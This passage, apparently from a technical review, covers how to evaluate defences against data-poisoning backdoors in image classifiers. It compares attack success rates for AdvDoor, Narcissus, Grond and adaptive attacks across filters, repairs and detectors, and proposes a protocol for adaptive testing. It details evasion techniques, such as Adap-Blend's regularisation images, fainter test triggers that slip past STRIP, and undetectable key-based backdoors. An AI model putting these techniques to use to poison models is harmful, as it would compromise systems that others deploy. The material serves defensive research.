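The control network must match the victim's architecture and training recipe, but it must not be the surrogate. The attacker fitted the pattern to the surrogate, so the pattern will probably work better on it than on other clean networks. Several independently trained networks give a fairer estimate. For Narcissus, the tester should repeat the control at every strength used at test time, since a pattern that does little at 16/255 may fool many clean networks at 48/255.

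Lederer and colleagues ran this control on CIFAR-10 for three network types, but show the results only as dotted lines on a graph. They also found that their attack worked well on the networks for which they could compute a strong universal perturbation, and badly on the others. Part of their ASR may therefore come from the perturbation itself, though a stronger pattern could also be easier for the network to learn.

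Xu and Koffas report no such control. In one experiment they added noise to the weights of a Grond network and a clean one, but they left the clean network's ASR blank. Their other results offer an indirect check, because their AdvDoor and Grond attacks used the same pattern. After FT-SAM on CIFAR-10, the AdvDoor network assigned the target label to only 1.23% of triggered images, while the Grond network did so for 80.07%. The pattern therefore has little effect on at least one repaired network, and most of Grond's remaining ASR probably comes from its backdoor.

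On GTSRB, where the pattern was twice as strong, the missing control makes the results hard to interpret. FT-SAM cut AdvDoor's ASR from 99.99% to 32.26%. The share of the backdoor's effect that remains is

$$\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{repaired}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{clean}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{backdoored}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{clean}}}$$

FT-SAM would have left about 31% of the backdoor's effect if a clean network had an ASR of 2%, but only about 3% if a clean network had an ASR of 30%.

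A repair can also change how sensitive a network is to perturbations in general, so the tester should apply the same repair to a clean network and measure its ASR before and after.

### Repair methods

Fine-Pruning hardly affected any of the perturbation triggers in Xu and Koffas's study. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate after pruning was still 98.69% for AdvDoor, 96.54% for Narcissus and 99.73% for Grond. An aligned trigger uses neurons that real objects also activate, so pruning does not remove those neurons.

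FT-SAM was the strongest repair method overall. It cut Narcissus's attack success rate (ASR) to 23.98% on CIFAR-10, but only to 54.55% on GTSRB. Two perturbation triggers can respond very differently to the same defence. On CIFAR-10, CLP reduced AdvDoor's ASR to 6.13% but left Narcissus's at 97.82%.

Grond's ASR stayed at 80% or higher after all nine repairs on CIFAR-10. On GTSRB, the lowest of three results was 71.84%, with FT-SAM. Most of the repairs used only 1% of the training images as clean data, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10. Earlier tests of these methods typically used 5%, so a tester should repeat the experiment with 2,500 images before concluding that the methods can't remove Grond's backdoor.

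Grond was also less robust in some other settings:

- On DenseNet-121, FT-SAM cut the ASR to 16.91%, even though the attacker used a surrogate of the same type.
- On InceptionNeXt-Tiny, FT-SAM left 90.14% when the surrogate had the same architecture, but only 2.17% when the surrogate was a ResNet-18.
- With changed labels and a 5% poisoning rate on ResNet-18, FT-SAM cut the ASR from 100% to zero.

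Xu and Koffas conclude that changing the labels makes Grond easier to remove, but their figures don't support this at every poisoning rate. At 0.5%, FT-SAM left an ASR of 99.04% for the dirty-label version and 76.92% for the clean-label one. The poisoning rate seems to matter as much as the labels, and repeated runs would show how stable these results are.

Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small perturbations, did not reliably defend ResNet-18 against the Grond trigger. It raised accuracy under PGD, a standard adversarial attack, from 3.82% to 62.24%, but the trigger still succeeded on 89.69% of images.

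These two figures are hard to reconcile if PGD had the same limit of 8/255 as the trigger. About 90% of test images are not birds, and the trigger causes the network to classify 89.69% of those as birds. At most 19% of all test images could then resist every perturbation within the limit. Either PGD failed to find the trigger on many images, or its limit was smaller. The result does not refute Tran and colleagues' argument that a hardened network would resist any trigger within its limit, because this network was not hardened against all such perturbations. Testers who use adversarial training should include the trigger among the perturbations when they measure robustness.

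### Filters and input screens

Filters that look for unusual latent representations have a hard task here because the poisoned images are real birds with correct labels, and the pattern makes them resemble birds more closely. Lederer and colleagues tested Activation Clustering against their own clean-label attack, which uses a universal perturbation as the trigger and then adjusts the poisoned images so that training on them also teaches the trigger. With the filter, the ASR was still 71.28%, and clean accuracy fell from 82.64% to 73.13%. Their undefended networks were about ten points less accurate than the CIFAR-10 networks in most other studies, so this test needs repeating on more accurate ones.

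Xu and Koffas tried a filter called CT on Grond's poisoned data. CT trains a network on the suspect data mixed with clean images that carry random labels. The random labels should prevent the network from learning ordinary objects but leave the link between trigger and target intact. CT then flags the images whose given labels the network still predicts.

At a 5% poisoning rate, CT caught 2,499 of 2,500 poisoned images and flagged only 1.4% of clean ones. At 2.5%, it caught 115 of 1,250, or 9%, and flagged 15% of clean images, so flagging images at random would have worked better. At 1%, it caught 42%, but only 3% of the images it flagged were poisoned.

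Xu and Koffas explain the failures by noting that the pattern consists of ordinary target-class features, which the random labels also disrupt. This doesn't explain the near-perfect result at 5%. At that rate, half of all bird images carried the same pattern, which may have made it a strong enough clue on its own. Tests at 3% and 4%, with several runs each, would show whether there is a threshold.

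Since Grond's attacker controls training, the CT result counts only as a test of clean-label poisoning with Grond's pattern.

Input screens did no better. SCALE-UP, which brightens each image and checks whether its label stays the same, had an AUROC of 0.546 at a 5% poisoning rate and 0.403 at 0.5%. IBD-PSC scales up the network's parameters instead and flags images whose predictions remain stable. It detected none of the Grond images, although its AUROC was above 0.999 against both a patch trigger and Blended.

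At a 1% poisoning rate, IBD-PSC's AUROC was 0.063, so triggered images nearly always scored as less suspicious than clean ones. Reversing the score would give 0.937. The trigger may push images just barely across the decision boundary, so that a small change to the network alters their label. A screen that flagged both unusually stable and unusually unstable predictions might therefore catch Grond, though it would also raise more false alarms. It would need to be tested with both thresholds set from clean images alone before it could count as a working defence.

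### Why detectors caught AdvDoor and missed Narcissus

In November 2025, Abad and colleagues tested three model detectors, Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN, on ten poisoned networks. The detectors caught successful AdvDoor attacks across different architectures but missed successful Narcissus attacks. The useful results come from CIFAR-100. Neither attack worked on MNIST, where the attack success rate was below 6%, so failing to flag those networks is not a serious error.

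False alarms alone can't explain the result, even though UNICORN flags many clean networks, because a detector that flagged everything would also have flagged the Narcissus networks.

The labels and the amount of poison probably explain much of the difference. An AdvDoor attacker relabels images from other classes, so the network has to learn the pattern because it is the only good predictor of the new label. A Narcissus attacker poisons images whose ordinary features already predict their label. Narcissus can also only poison images from the target class, which has just 500 training images on CIFAR-100. AdvDoor has no such limit, and the survey's main experiments used poisoning rates of up to 20%, or 10,000 images.

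AdvDoor's backdoors were stronger. Its average ASR on CIFAR-100 was 96–100% across four architectures, compared with 47–84% for Narcissus. A network that learned the trigger less thoroughly may have no small pattern that sends 99% of images to the target class, as Neural Cleanse requires.

Xu and Koffas ran five detectors on CIFAR-10 networks backdoored with Grond, using 20 networks at each poisoning rate. At 5% poisoning, Neural Cleanse and TABOR each flagged five of the 20, BTI-DBF flagged three, and FeatureRE and UNICORN flagged none. At 0.5%, Neural Cleanse flagged one. Xu and Koffas report no false alarm rates on clean networks. Neural Cleanse's 25% detection rate is close to the 28% false alarm rate that Yang, Miller and Kesidis measured for it on clean CIFAR-10 networks, so its five detections may be very weak evidence that it can detect Grond.

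UNICORN's score of zero also depends on how the study counts detections. Xu and Koffas write that UNICORN tends to report every class as a target, even on clean networks. Yang, Miller and Kesidis flagged a network if any class had a working trigger, and under that rule the same output would always count as a detection.

Grond's pattern resembles AdvDoor's, but Grond keeps the original labels, poisons fewer images than a dirty-label attacker could, and suppresses the channels that stand out. Any of these differences could hide Grond from a detector that catches AdvDoor, so these studies don't contradict each other.

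A small experiment on CIFAR-10 could separate the causes. The tester would use one pattern from Grond and one from Narcissus, each with changed and unchanged labels, and poison 500 images in each of the four cases. Training the networks normally, without Grond's extra step, would rule out that step's effect. The tester would then run the same detectors on these networks and on clean ones. If the detectors caught both patterns only when the labels had changed, the labels would be the main cause.

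### Results by defence

The repair rows give the remaining ASR on CIFAR-10, followed by GTSRB where Xu and Koffas tested it. All their results use ResNet-18. The CIFAR-10 poisoning rate is 5% unless the table states otherwise. "n/t" means the studies discussed here did not test the pairing.

| Defence | Label-consistent | AdvDoor | Narcissus | Grond | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 100% / 100% | 99.6% / 97.2% | 98.0% / 95.4% | Xu and Koffas |
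| Fine-Pruning | 93.6% | 98.7% | 96.5% | 99.7% | As above |
| ANP | 24.4% | 28.8% | 49.2% | 94.0% | As above |
| CLP | 0.4% | 6.1% / 66.4% | 97.8% / 97.6% | 87.9% / 93.2% | As above |
| RNP | 33.6% | 44.6% | 94.6% | 85.2% | As above |
| Plain fine-tuning | 88.5% | 68.7% | 92.9% | 94.3% | As above |
| FT-SAM | 1.9% | 1.2% / 32.3% | 24.0% / 54.6% | 80.1% / 71.8% | As above |
| I-BAU | 5.1% | 17.0% / 38.2% | 51.7% / 80.7% | 93.9% / 94.3% | As above |
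| FST | 13.1% | 100% | 54.2% | 99.9% | As above |
| BTI-DBF, as a repair | 4.4% | 100% | 98.1% | 99.0% | As above |
| ShrinkPad | 4.8% | n/t | n/t | n/t | Li and colleagues; ResNet-34 |
| Neural Cleanse, as a detector | n/t | Caught, CIFAR-100 | Missed, CIFAR-100 | 5 of 20 networks | Abad and colleagues; Xu and Koffas for Grond |
| UNICORN | n/t | Caught, CIFAR-100 | Missed, CIFAR-100 | 0 of 20 networks | As above |
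| BAN | n/t | Caught, CIFAR-100 | Missed, CIFAR-100 | n/t | Abad and colleagues |
| TABOR | n/t | n/t | n/t | 5 of 20 networks | Xu and Koffas |
| FeatureRE | n/t | n/t | n/t | 0 of 20 networks | As above |
| BTI-DBF, as a detector | n/t | n/t | n/t | 3 of 20 networks | As above |
| CT | n/t | n/t | n/t | Caught 100% of poisoned images; 42% at a 1% rate | As above |
| SCALE-UP | n/t | n/t | n/t | AUROC 0.546 | As above |
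| IBD-PSC | n/t | n/t | n/t | AUROC 0.570; 0.063 at a 1% rate | As above |

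## Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

An attacker who has read the paper on a defence can see which sign of a backdoor the defence looks for and change the attack to weaken that sign. Researchers call this an adaptive attack.

### Why a fixed list of attacks gives an optimistic estimate

The highest attack success rate (ASR) on a fixed list of attacks is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because the attacker can invent an attack that isn't on the list. The designers of a defence usually know the list while they work, so they may choose settings that suit only those attacks. Lists also go out of date. For example, Yang and colleagues published Checkerboard in 2026, so earlier defence papers could not include it.

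Even a small change to an attack can matter. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, He, Xing and colleagues (2023) kept the trigger and changed only which images the attacker poisons. The attacker scores every image with a surrogate model trained on clean data, then picks those where the model's confidence is nearly equal for the true class and the target class, such as a plane that looks a little like a bird. These images already lie close to the target class, so they stand out less after the attacker relabels them.

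On CIFAR-10, with 100 poisoned images and a patch trigger, this selection lowered the undefended ASR from 99.9% with randomly chosen images to 93.6%. But it raised the ASR after Spectral Signatures from 0.5% to 20.2% and after Neural Cleanse from 1.1% to 24.6%, so testing only with randomly chosen images would have overstated how well both defences work.

### What makes an adaptive test fair

The attacker should know the method and its settings, but not what a defender can keep secret, such as the random draws or the images in the clean reserve set. The attacker must stay within the attacker model that the defence was built for. Many earlier attacks on latent separation assumed the attacker controls training, as Grond does, so they provide little evidence of how well a filter works when it is meant to stop attackers who only poison the data.

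*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) assumes that attackers can see the whole training set and know the defence, but can influence training only by adding poisoned images. The defence uses both the suspect model and CLIP, a separate model trained on images and text, so the paper tests an attack on each. One varies the position and strength of the SIG stripes, and the other mixes image features to mislead CLIP.

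Each defence needs to be tested with an attack that targets the signal it uses. *TED-LaST* (2025) describes how attackers can reduce the latent separation that SCAn needs, change the entropy that STRIP measures, or make a triggered image respond consistently to the corruptions that TeCo applies. An attack that defeats one of these detectors may not affect the other two.

An adaptive attack has to evade the defence and still plant a working backdoor. An attacker who adds no trigger evades every filter but has no backdoor. The tester should judge an adaptive attack by its attack success rate (ASR) after the defence, and also check that the attack weakened the signal it was designed to weaken.

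Zhu and colleagues tested TR, their method that traps the backdoor in a removable branch, against an attacker who knows how it works. TR relies on networks learning triggers quickly, so the attacker optimises a faint trigger, limited to 8/255 per pixel value, to slow that learning. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.99% without a defence and 0% with TR. This is good evidence for TR only if the network learned the poisoned images more slowly, which a plot of the loss on those images would show. The attack was also rather conspicuous, because clean accuracy without the defence was 88.23%, about six points below normal for this network. With TR, it was 94.49%.

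### Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) presented the best-known adaptive attacks on filters in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. They suggest two reasons why poisoned and clean images usually form separate groups in a network's latent representations. The network may learn a response to the trigger so strong that it outweighs its response to everything else in the image. It may also learn the trigger as a separate shortcut, unrelated to recognising objects.

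Their attacks counter both tendencies by adding the trigger to some images without changing the labels. For a triggered image with true label y and target label t, the label in the training set is

$$\tilde y = \begin{cases} t & \text{with probability } 1-\eta \\ y & \text{with probability } \eta \end{cases}$$

Qi and colleagues call the first group payload images and the second group regularisation images. In Adap-Blend, η is 1/2. The attacker draws images from all ten CIFAR-10 classes, so about 55% of triggered images carry the target label, because half are payload images and a tenth of the rest already belonged to the target class. In Adap-Patch, η is 2/3 and the share is about 40%. A network that relied only on the trigger would often be wrong, so it has to combine the trigger with features of the object.

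Regularisation images also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker uses a weaker trigger in training than at test time. Adap-Blend cuts its blended picture into 16 pieces and adds a random half of them to each training image at α = 0.15. At test time it adds the whole picture at α = 0.2. Averaged over the image, the test trigger is about 2.7 times as strong (0.2 against 0.075). Adap-Patch gives each training image one of four faint patches, then uses two of them at full strength at test time. Varying the trigger should also keep the poisoned images from forming a tight cluster.

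The table shows the share of payload images that survived each filter. On CIFAR-10, every attack used 150 payload images, or 0.3% of the training set. On GTSRB, the payload was 0.3% for the blended attacks and 0.5% for the patch attacks. All networks are ResNet-20.

| Attack | ASR, no defence | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 89.0% | 46% | 100% | 100% | 4% |
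| CIFAR-10, Adap-Blend | 76.5% | 87% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 99.9% | 2% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch | 97.5% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB, Blended | 86.4% | 29% | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB, Adap-Blend | 82.2% | 57% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB, patch | 99.5% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| GTSRB, Adap-Patch | 63.1% | 26% | 100% | 64% | 100% |

SPECTRE's results on CIFAR-10 are the clearest evidence that adaptation works. After filtering and retraining, the ASR was 5.7% for ordinary Blended and 69.0% for Adap-Blend. Adap-Blend's undefended ASR is 12.5 points lower, but an attacker who expects SPECTRE would accept that loss. It is also below the 90% minimum suggested for the test suite, but that minimum should not exclude an attack that gives up some success for stealth.

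Other entries in the table are less informative about adaptation. Activation Clustering and SCAn missed every ordinary Blended image on CIFAR-10, and SPECTRE missed every one on GTSRB, so the attacker had no need to adapt. Without the ordinary attack as a control, a reader might credit the adaptive design with defeating filters that were already failing.

Adap-Patch lost little ASR on CIFAR-10 but 36 points on GTSRB. On GTSRB, Spectral Signatures also removed about three-quarters of the attack's payload, along with a quarter of the clean images. Qi and colleagues do not report the ASR after this filtering, so it is unclear how well the remaining payload would keep the backdoor working.

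The comparison is fairly generous to the filters, because Qi and colleagues trained networks with and without data augmentation, which can change how well a filter works, and reported whichever result was better for the defence. How to count the poisoned images is less clear, since Adap-Blend alters 300 CIFAR-10 images and Adap-Patch 450 when regularisation images are included with the payload. When Qi and colleagues gave the ordinary attacks 300 poisoned images as well, SPECTRE still removed at least 98.7% of them. They also ran Adap-Patch's four triggers without regularisation images, and SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poisoned images, so the unusual patches alone don't explain the evasion.

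### How much success the attacker gives up

Qi and colleagues varied the number of regularisation images in Adap-Blend while keeping 150 payload images. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

| Regularisation images | ASR, no defence | Payload removed by SPECTRE | ASR after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
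| 200 | 74.1% | 0.0% | 78.2% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0.0% | 62.8% |

This attacker does best with around 200 regularisation images. With fewer, SPECTRE removes more of the payload, and with many more, the backdoor gets weaker. A tester who tried only 50 would conclude that SPECTRE resists the attack moderately well. The ASR is sometimes higher after SPECTRE than before it, probably because of chance differences between training runs.

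Using a weaker, varied trigger in training also matters. With regularisation images but the same full trigger in training and at test time, the undefended ASR was only 52.1%, and SPECTRE lowered it to 32.5%. The number of payload images also has to fall within a limited range. With 50, Adap-Blend's ASR was 18.1%, and with 1,000, the filters started to detect the poison again.

Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend target latent separation, and other kinds of defence still stop them in some cases. Repair with Neural Cleanse cut Adap-Patch's ASR to 2.2%, and NAD cut Adap-Blend's to 9.5%. Stopping Adap-Blend therefore doesn't count as passing an adaptive test for a later defence that doesn't use latent separation. For example, Zhao and Wressnegger tested ABCS against a fixed list of eight attacks that included Adap-Blend, but Adap-Blend wasn't designed to evade ABCS, which relies on how long a network's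 prediction for an image stays uncertain.

When used to screen inputs at a 10% false alarm rate, STRIP flagged 99% of images with Adap-Patch's usual pair of test triggers, so at most 1% could get past it. With a fainter pair, the ASR fell from 97.5% to 59.7%, but STRIP flagged only 35% of triggered images. At least 24.7% of them (59.7 − 35) must therefore have passed STRIP and received the target label. The attacker only had to change the trigger at test time and needed no new training data.

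According to He and colleagues, who added their selection rule to both attacks, Adap-Blend's ASR after Spectral Signatures rose from 62.0% to 70.1%. This result needs replicating because eight of their baseline figures match those of Qi and colleagues to the decimal, even though the studies used different networks and poisoning rates. These figures cover both attacks without a defence and with Spectral Signatures, STRIP and Neural Cleanse. The two STRIP figures are success rates in the paper by He and colleagues but shares of removed images in the one by Qi and colleagues.

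### Several attacks at once

An attacker who knows that a defence is designed for one target class can plant several backdoors. Separate attackers who poison the same public data could also do this by accident. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, combined seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and six on GTSRB. The triggers used on both datasets were a small patch, a single pixel, two blended patterns, a pattern in the image's frequencies and SIG-style stripes. The seventh attack on CIFAR-10 was Narcissus. Each attack had its own target class, and no image carried more than one trigger.

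Together, the attacks poisoned about 8% of CIFAR-10 and 10% of GTSRB. Clean accuracy hardly changed, at 91.76% on CIFAR-10 and 97.09% on GTSRB. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over the attacks, first when each was alone in the training data and then when all were present. Cognitive Distillation looks for images whose activations depend on a very small part of the picture. BaDLoss is the defence that Alex and colleagues propose.

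| Defence | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, together | GTSRB, alone | GTSRB, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% | 89.2% |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.6% | 81.1% | 9.7% | 89.2% |
| Activation Clustering | 66.3% | 83.2% | 59.5% | 88.8% |
| Spectral Signatures | 21.7% | 46.4% | 50.9% | 80.8% |
| Frequency analysis | 9.9% | 28.5% | 61.2% | 73.9% |
| ABL, filter version | 81.3% | 63.9% | 45.5% | 86.2% |
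| Cognitive Distillation | 50.5% | 67.2% | 69.7% | 81.7% |
| BaDLoss | 4.0% | 8.0% | 32.7% | 10.3% |

Neural Cleanse declined the most from its single-attack results. With all the attacks present, its clean accuracy and every ASR are identical to those of the undefended network, so it presumably flagged no class and removed nothing. Alex and colleagues attribute this to the large number of target classes, which makes the median mask small too. That explanation fits CIFAR-10, where seven of the ten classes were targets, but not GTSRB, where only six of the 43 were, since six small masks would barely move the median. The mask sizes for each class would show what went wrong on GTSRB.

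One backdoor can also make another more effective. On GTSRB, the single-pixel attack had an attack success rate of 1% alone and 93% when the model also contained other backdoors. Alex and colleagues suspect that the patch trigger in the same corner made the network more sensitive to that area. On CIFAR-10, adding the other backdoors lowered the single-pixel attack's success rate from 67% to 35%, so a tester can't predict the combined result from separate tests.

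The defences were tuned on CIFAR-10 and applied to GTSRB with the same settings. This is a good rule because it exposes settings that suit only one dataset. On CIFAR-10, frequency analysis removed so much data that clean accuracy fell to 9.84%, though it looks like the second-best defence there. On GTSRB, it kept accuracy at 97.43% but did little to stop the attacks. Most of the attacks on GTSRB were also used on CIFAR-10, so holding back a few attacks as well as a dataset would make the test stricter.

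BaDLoss tracks each image's loss over 30 epochs and compares it with the losses of 250 trusted images. It deletes the 40% of images whose losses differ most, then trains a new network on the rest. Spectral Signatures, ABL and Cognitive Distillation deleted only 15% in these tests, so part of BaDLoss's lead may come from deleting more. BaDLoss lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about three points, and on GTSRB the frequency attack still succeeded on 49% of images. Alex and colleagues acknowledge that an informed attacker could choose a trigger and a poisoning rate that make the network learn poisoned images at the same pace as clean ones, which would be the adaptive test for BaDLoss.

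### Can a backdoor be told apart from a natural feature?

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that no defence can work against every possible trigger. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet without changing the labels, and the trained network then tended to classify other animals in hats as cats. But a collection of cat photographs could contain hats by chance, and nothing in the images or labels would reveal whether an attacker had put them there.

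Some features act as triggers even though no attacker planted them. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet network classify it as "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image makes the label "deer" more likely. A filter that removed every feature with this effect would also remove features the network needs.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must make an assumption, stated or not, about the attack or the clean data. Jin and colleagues, for example, assume that training on poisoned images doesn't help a model classify clean ones. This may not hold for a clean-label attack, because a poisoned image labelled "bird" still shows a bird. An adaptive attacker can target any such assumption.

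Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. For a feature φ, let g(k) be the network's average margin on images with that feature when k other training images have it. The margin measures how strongly the network favours an image's given label. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such image:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

For a backdoor to work, the margin g(0) must be low, because a network trained without poisoned images ignores the trigger, and g(p) must be high, where p is the number of poisoned images. The margin must therefore rise steeply somewhere in between. They argue that if a natural feature were stronger than the planted trigger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one.

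To estimate strength without knowing the trigger, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and measured how much each training image affected the networks' output on every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly support one another and deleted the images that appeared most often in these groups. In eight tests with dirty-label and clean-label attacks, robust accuracy after retraining was within one point of clean accuracy, which had fallen by 1.6 to 3.3 points. The method requires a great deal of computation, since training the networks one after another would take more than eleven days even at ten seconds each.

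The assumption failed at first in one test, where the attacker had poisoned 5% of the images, or 2,500. Suppose the margin rises until the training data contain 1,000 poisoned images and then stays flat. A random half of the dataset contains about 1,250 poisoned images, so adding one more makes no difference and the measured strength is zero. When the subsets were reduced to 30% of the dataset, with about 750 poisoned images each, the AUROC for separating poisoned from clean images by estimated strength rose from 0.61 to 0.99. But Khaddaj and colleagues noticed the failure because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender would not have that information, and so would not know that the subsets were too large.

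Alex and colleagues object that some backdoors are harder to learn than ordinary images. In their tests, a network learned a faint blended noise pattern more slowly than clean images at a low poisoning rate and faster at a high one. This is evidence against defences that rely only on fast learning, such as ABL. It is weaker evidence against Khaddaj and colleagues, who measure the effect of adding one more poisoned image rather than the speed of training. A network could learn a trigger late and still depend heavily on each example of it.

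A more practical objection is that an attacker's trigger can work without being the strongest one available. If antlers were a stronger feature than the picture Adap-Blend uses as its trigger, the filter could delete images of deer and leave the backdoor in place. The eight tests include no adaptive attack, so testing the filter against Adap-Blend would be a useful next step.

The argument also concerns a defender who has only the suspect dataset. A trusted reserve set adds information, since a network trained on other cat photographs might show that hats don't normally mean "cat". The defender must then assume that the reserve set is clean and large enough to reveal the difference.

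*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes how an attacker who controls training can plant a backdoor so that the model looks exactly like an honestly trained one. Anyone with a secret key can then change any input slightly and have it misclassified. Verifying that the attacker followed the agreed training algorithm isn't enough, because the attacker can also hide a backdoor by manipulating the algorithm's random numbers. This is a theoretical limit on model detectors, whereas the hats and antlers example mainly concerns filters.

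### A protocol for an adaptive test

1. Write down the defence's assumption as something measurable, such as "poisoned images have lower loss after five epochs". If the defence has several parts, do this for each one.
2. State what the attacker knows and can change. Count every altered image in the poisoning rate, including those that keep their true labels.
3. Fix the defence's settings before designing the attack. Choose them on CIFAR-10 and keep them for GTSRB.
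4. Design an attack on each assumption and measure whether it weakened the signal. If it didn't, the test says little about the defence.
5. Vary the strength of the adaptation, as in the table of regularisation images, and repeat each setting with several random draws. Use separate runs to choose the best setting and to measure its final ASR.
6. Run the ordinary attack with the same trigger and the same number of altered images. Also apply the trigger to a clean network.
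7. Add a test with several target classes if the defence expects only one.
8. Report clean accuracy and ASR before and after the defence for every setting, including the attacks that failed. Give the worst ASR after the defence as the main result, and publish the attack code so that others can try to improve on it.

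## Checking whether a result holds for other datasets, models and settings

A defence that works on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB may fail on a dataset with more classes, on another type of network, or at another poisoning rate. Two large studies, the survey by Abad and colleagues and the BackdoorBench comparison by Wu and colleagues, help show where such failures occur.

### What 183 papers tested

Abad and colleagues collected the backdoor defence papers published at nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. They added STRIP and Fine-Pruning, which appeared elsewhere but are two of the most common baselines, for a total of 183 papers.

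The earlier figure, that over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, comes from their introduction. In their conclusion, they write that 73% were evaluated only on those two datasets. The second claim is much stronger and hard to reconcile with their finding that most papers use three datasets, so the first is safer to cite.

About 58% of the defences consider an adaptive attacker (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). Only about 5% report running time. Surprisingly few papers report clean accuracy (48% at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences). Some of the papers that omit it probably describe detectors, which leave the network unchanged. Most papers test one to five attacks, usually including a patch attack and Blended. They test these on one to three types of network, usually including a ResNet.

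### The survey's own experiments

Abad and colleagues ran their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, not CIFAR-10 or GTSRB. Their results therefore can't confirm or refute a published result on those two benchmarks, and can only show how the same code behaves on other datasets. CIFAR-100 is the closest match, but it has 100 classes with only 500 training images each.

The experiments used three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. A convolutional network builds up from small neighbourhoods of pixels, while a vision transformer cuts the image into squares and relates each square to all the others. The five attacks were a patch, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus, at poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, plus 0% for comparison. The 2,798 runs that finished took more than 170 days of computing time.

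Some attacks were weak even without a defence. On CIFAR-100, Blended's average attack success rate (ASR) was 37–51% on the convolutional networks, and WaNet's was 34–48% on all four networks. On ImageNet-1K, AdvDoor and Narcissus stayed below 2%, so a low ASR there does not show that a defence worked.

The table shows averages over attacks and networks. The "no attack" columns give clean accuracy on unpoisoned data, and the others give clean accuracy followed by ASR at a 1% poisoning rate.

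| Defence | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, 1% poison | ImageNet-1K, no attack | ImageNet-1K, 1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | – | 69.4% | – |
| PDB | 71.6% | 64.8% / 36.7% | No result | No result |
| NAD | 68.3% | 64.5% / 33.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% / 50.0% |
| Incompatibility clustering | 69.2% | 68.5% / 65.7% | No result | No result |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3% | 55.2% / 18.1% | 14.7% | 14.6% / 2.9% |
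| CBD | 44.1% | 59.9% / 46.0% | 31.2% | 32.7% / 27.8% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 40.2% / 24.6% | 1.2% | 2.1% / 0.9% |
| Meta-Sift | 12.6% | 12.3% / 22.7% | 70.9% | 70.8% / 0.2% |

PDB, which plants a defensive backdoor, and the repair method NAD gave the best balance of accuracy and ASR on the two smaller datasets. On MNIST, PDB kept clean accuracy at about 99% and the ASR below 10%. On CIFAR-100, both methods reduced the ASR for the simpler triggers to 1% or less, so their average ASRs of over 30% come mainly from harder triggers such as Narcissus.

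The average ASR for PDB and NAD falls to about 20% at a 5% poisoning rate, but this may only reflect a change in which attacks are averaged. The average excludes Narcissus at higher poisoning rates because its target class makes up only 1% of CIFAR-100.

Incompatibility clustering reduced the attack success rate to below 1% in most of its inventors' CIFAR-10 and GTSRB tests, but on CIFAR-100 the patch attack still succeeded on 93.8% of triggered images. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed fairly high, so the method probably kept most of the training set, including the poisoned images.

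On ImageNet-1K, NAD left networks with a clean accuracy of 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes, so its ASR of 50% is not evidence of partial success. The ASR was also 50% when the data had not been poisoned. A network that gives every image the same label has an ASR of either 0% or 100%, so about half of these networks may have output the target label every time.

### Why Meta-Sift's success needs a control

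Meta-Sift was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet-1K, but it lost most of its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, where it reached only 12.6%. This could be because the CIFAR-100 network was trained from scratch on the small set of images that Meta-Sift selects, and so learned little. The ImageNet networks may have started from pretrained weights and needed hardly any further training.

If so, the low ASR on ImageNet-1K may be due more to the pretrained weights than to Meta-Sift's selection. At a 20% poisoning rate, poisoned images would outnumber the target class's genuine ones by roughly 200 to one, so a method would probably struggle to pick mostly genuine images for that class. Yet the ASR was only 1.4%. A tester could check by training the same network on a random subset of the same size. If its ASR is just as low, the selection did not help lower it.

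### Transformers, and what pretraining changes

Trap and Replace, which confines the backdoor to a replaceable part of the network, cut the average attack success rate on CIFAR-100 to about 7% with DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% with ViT-B/16. On MNIST, many defences kept accuracy high on the convolutional networks but lowered it on the transformer. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) also reports that defences work much less well on transformers, citing BackdoorBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard.

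Some methods depend on parts that a transformer normally lacks. Wu and colleagues note that the pruning method ANP uses information from batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages over a batch of images. Standard vision transformers use a different kind of normalisation, so testing ANP on them requires adapting it first.

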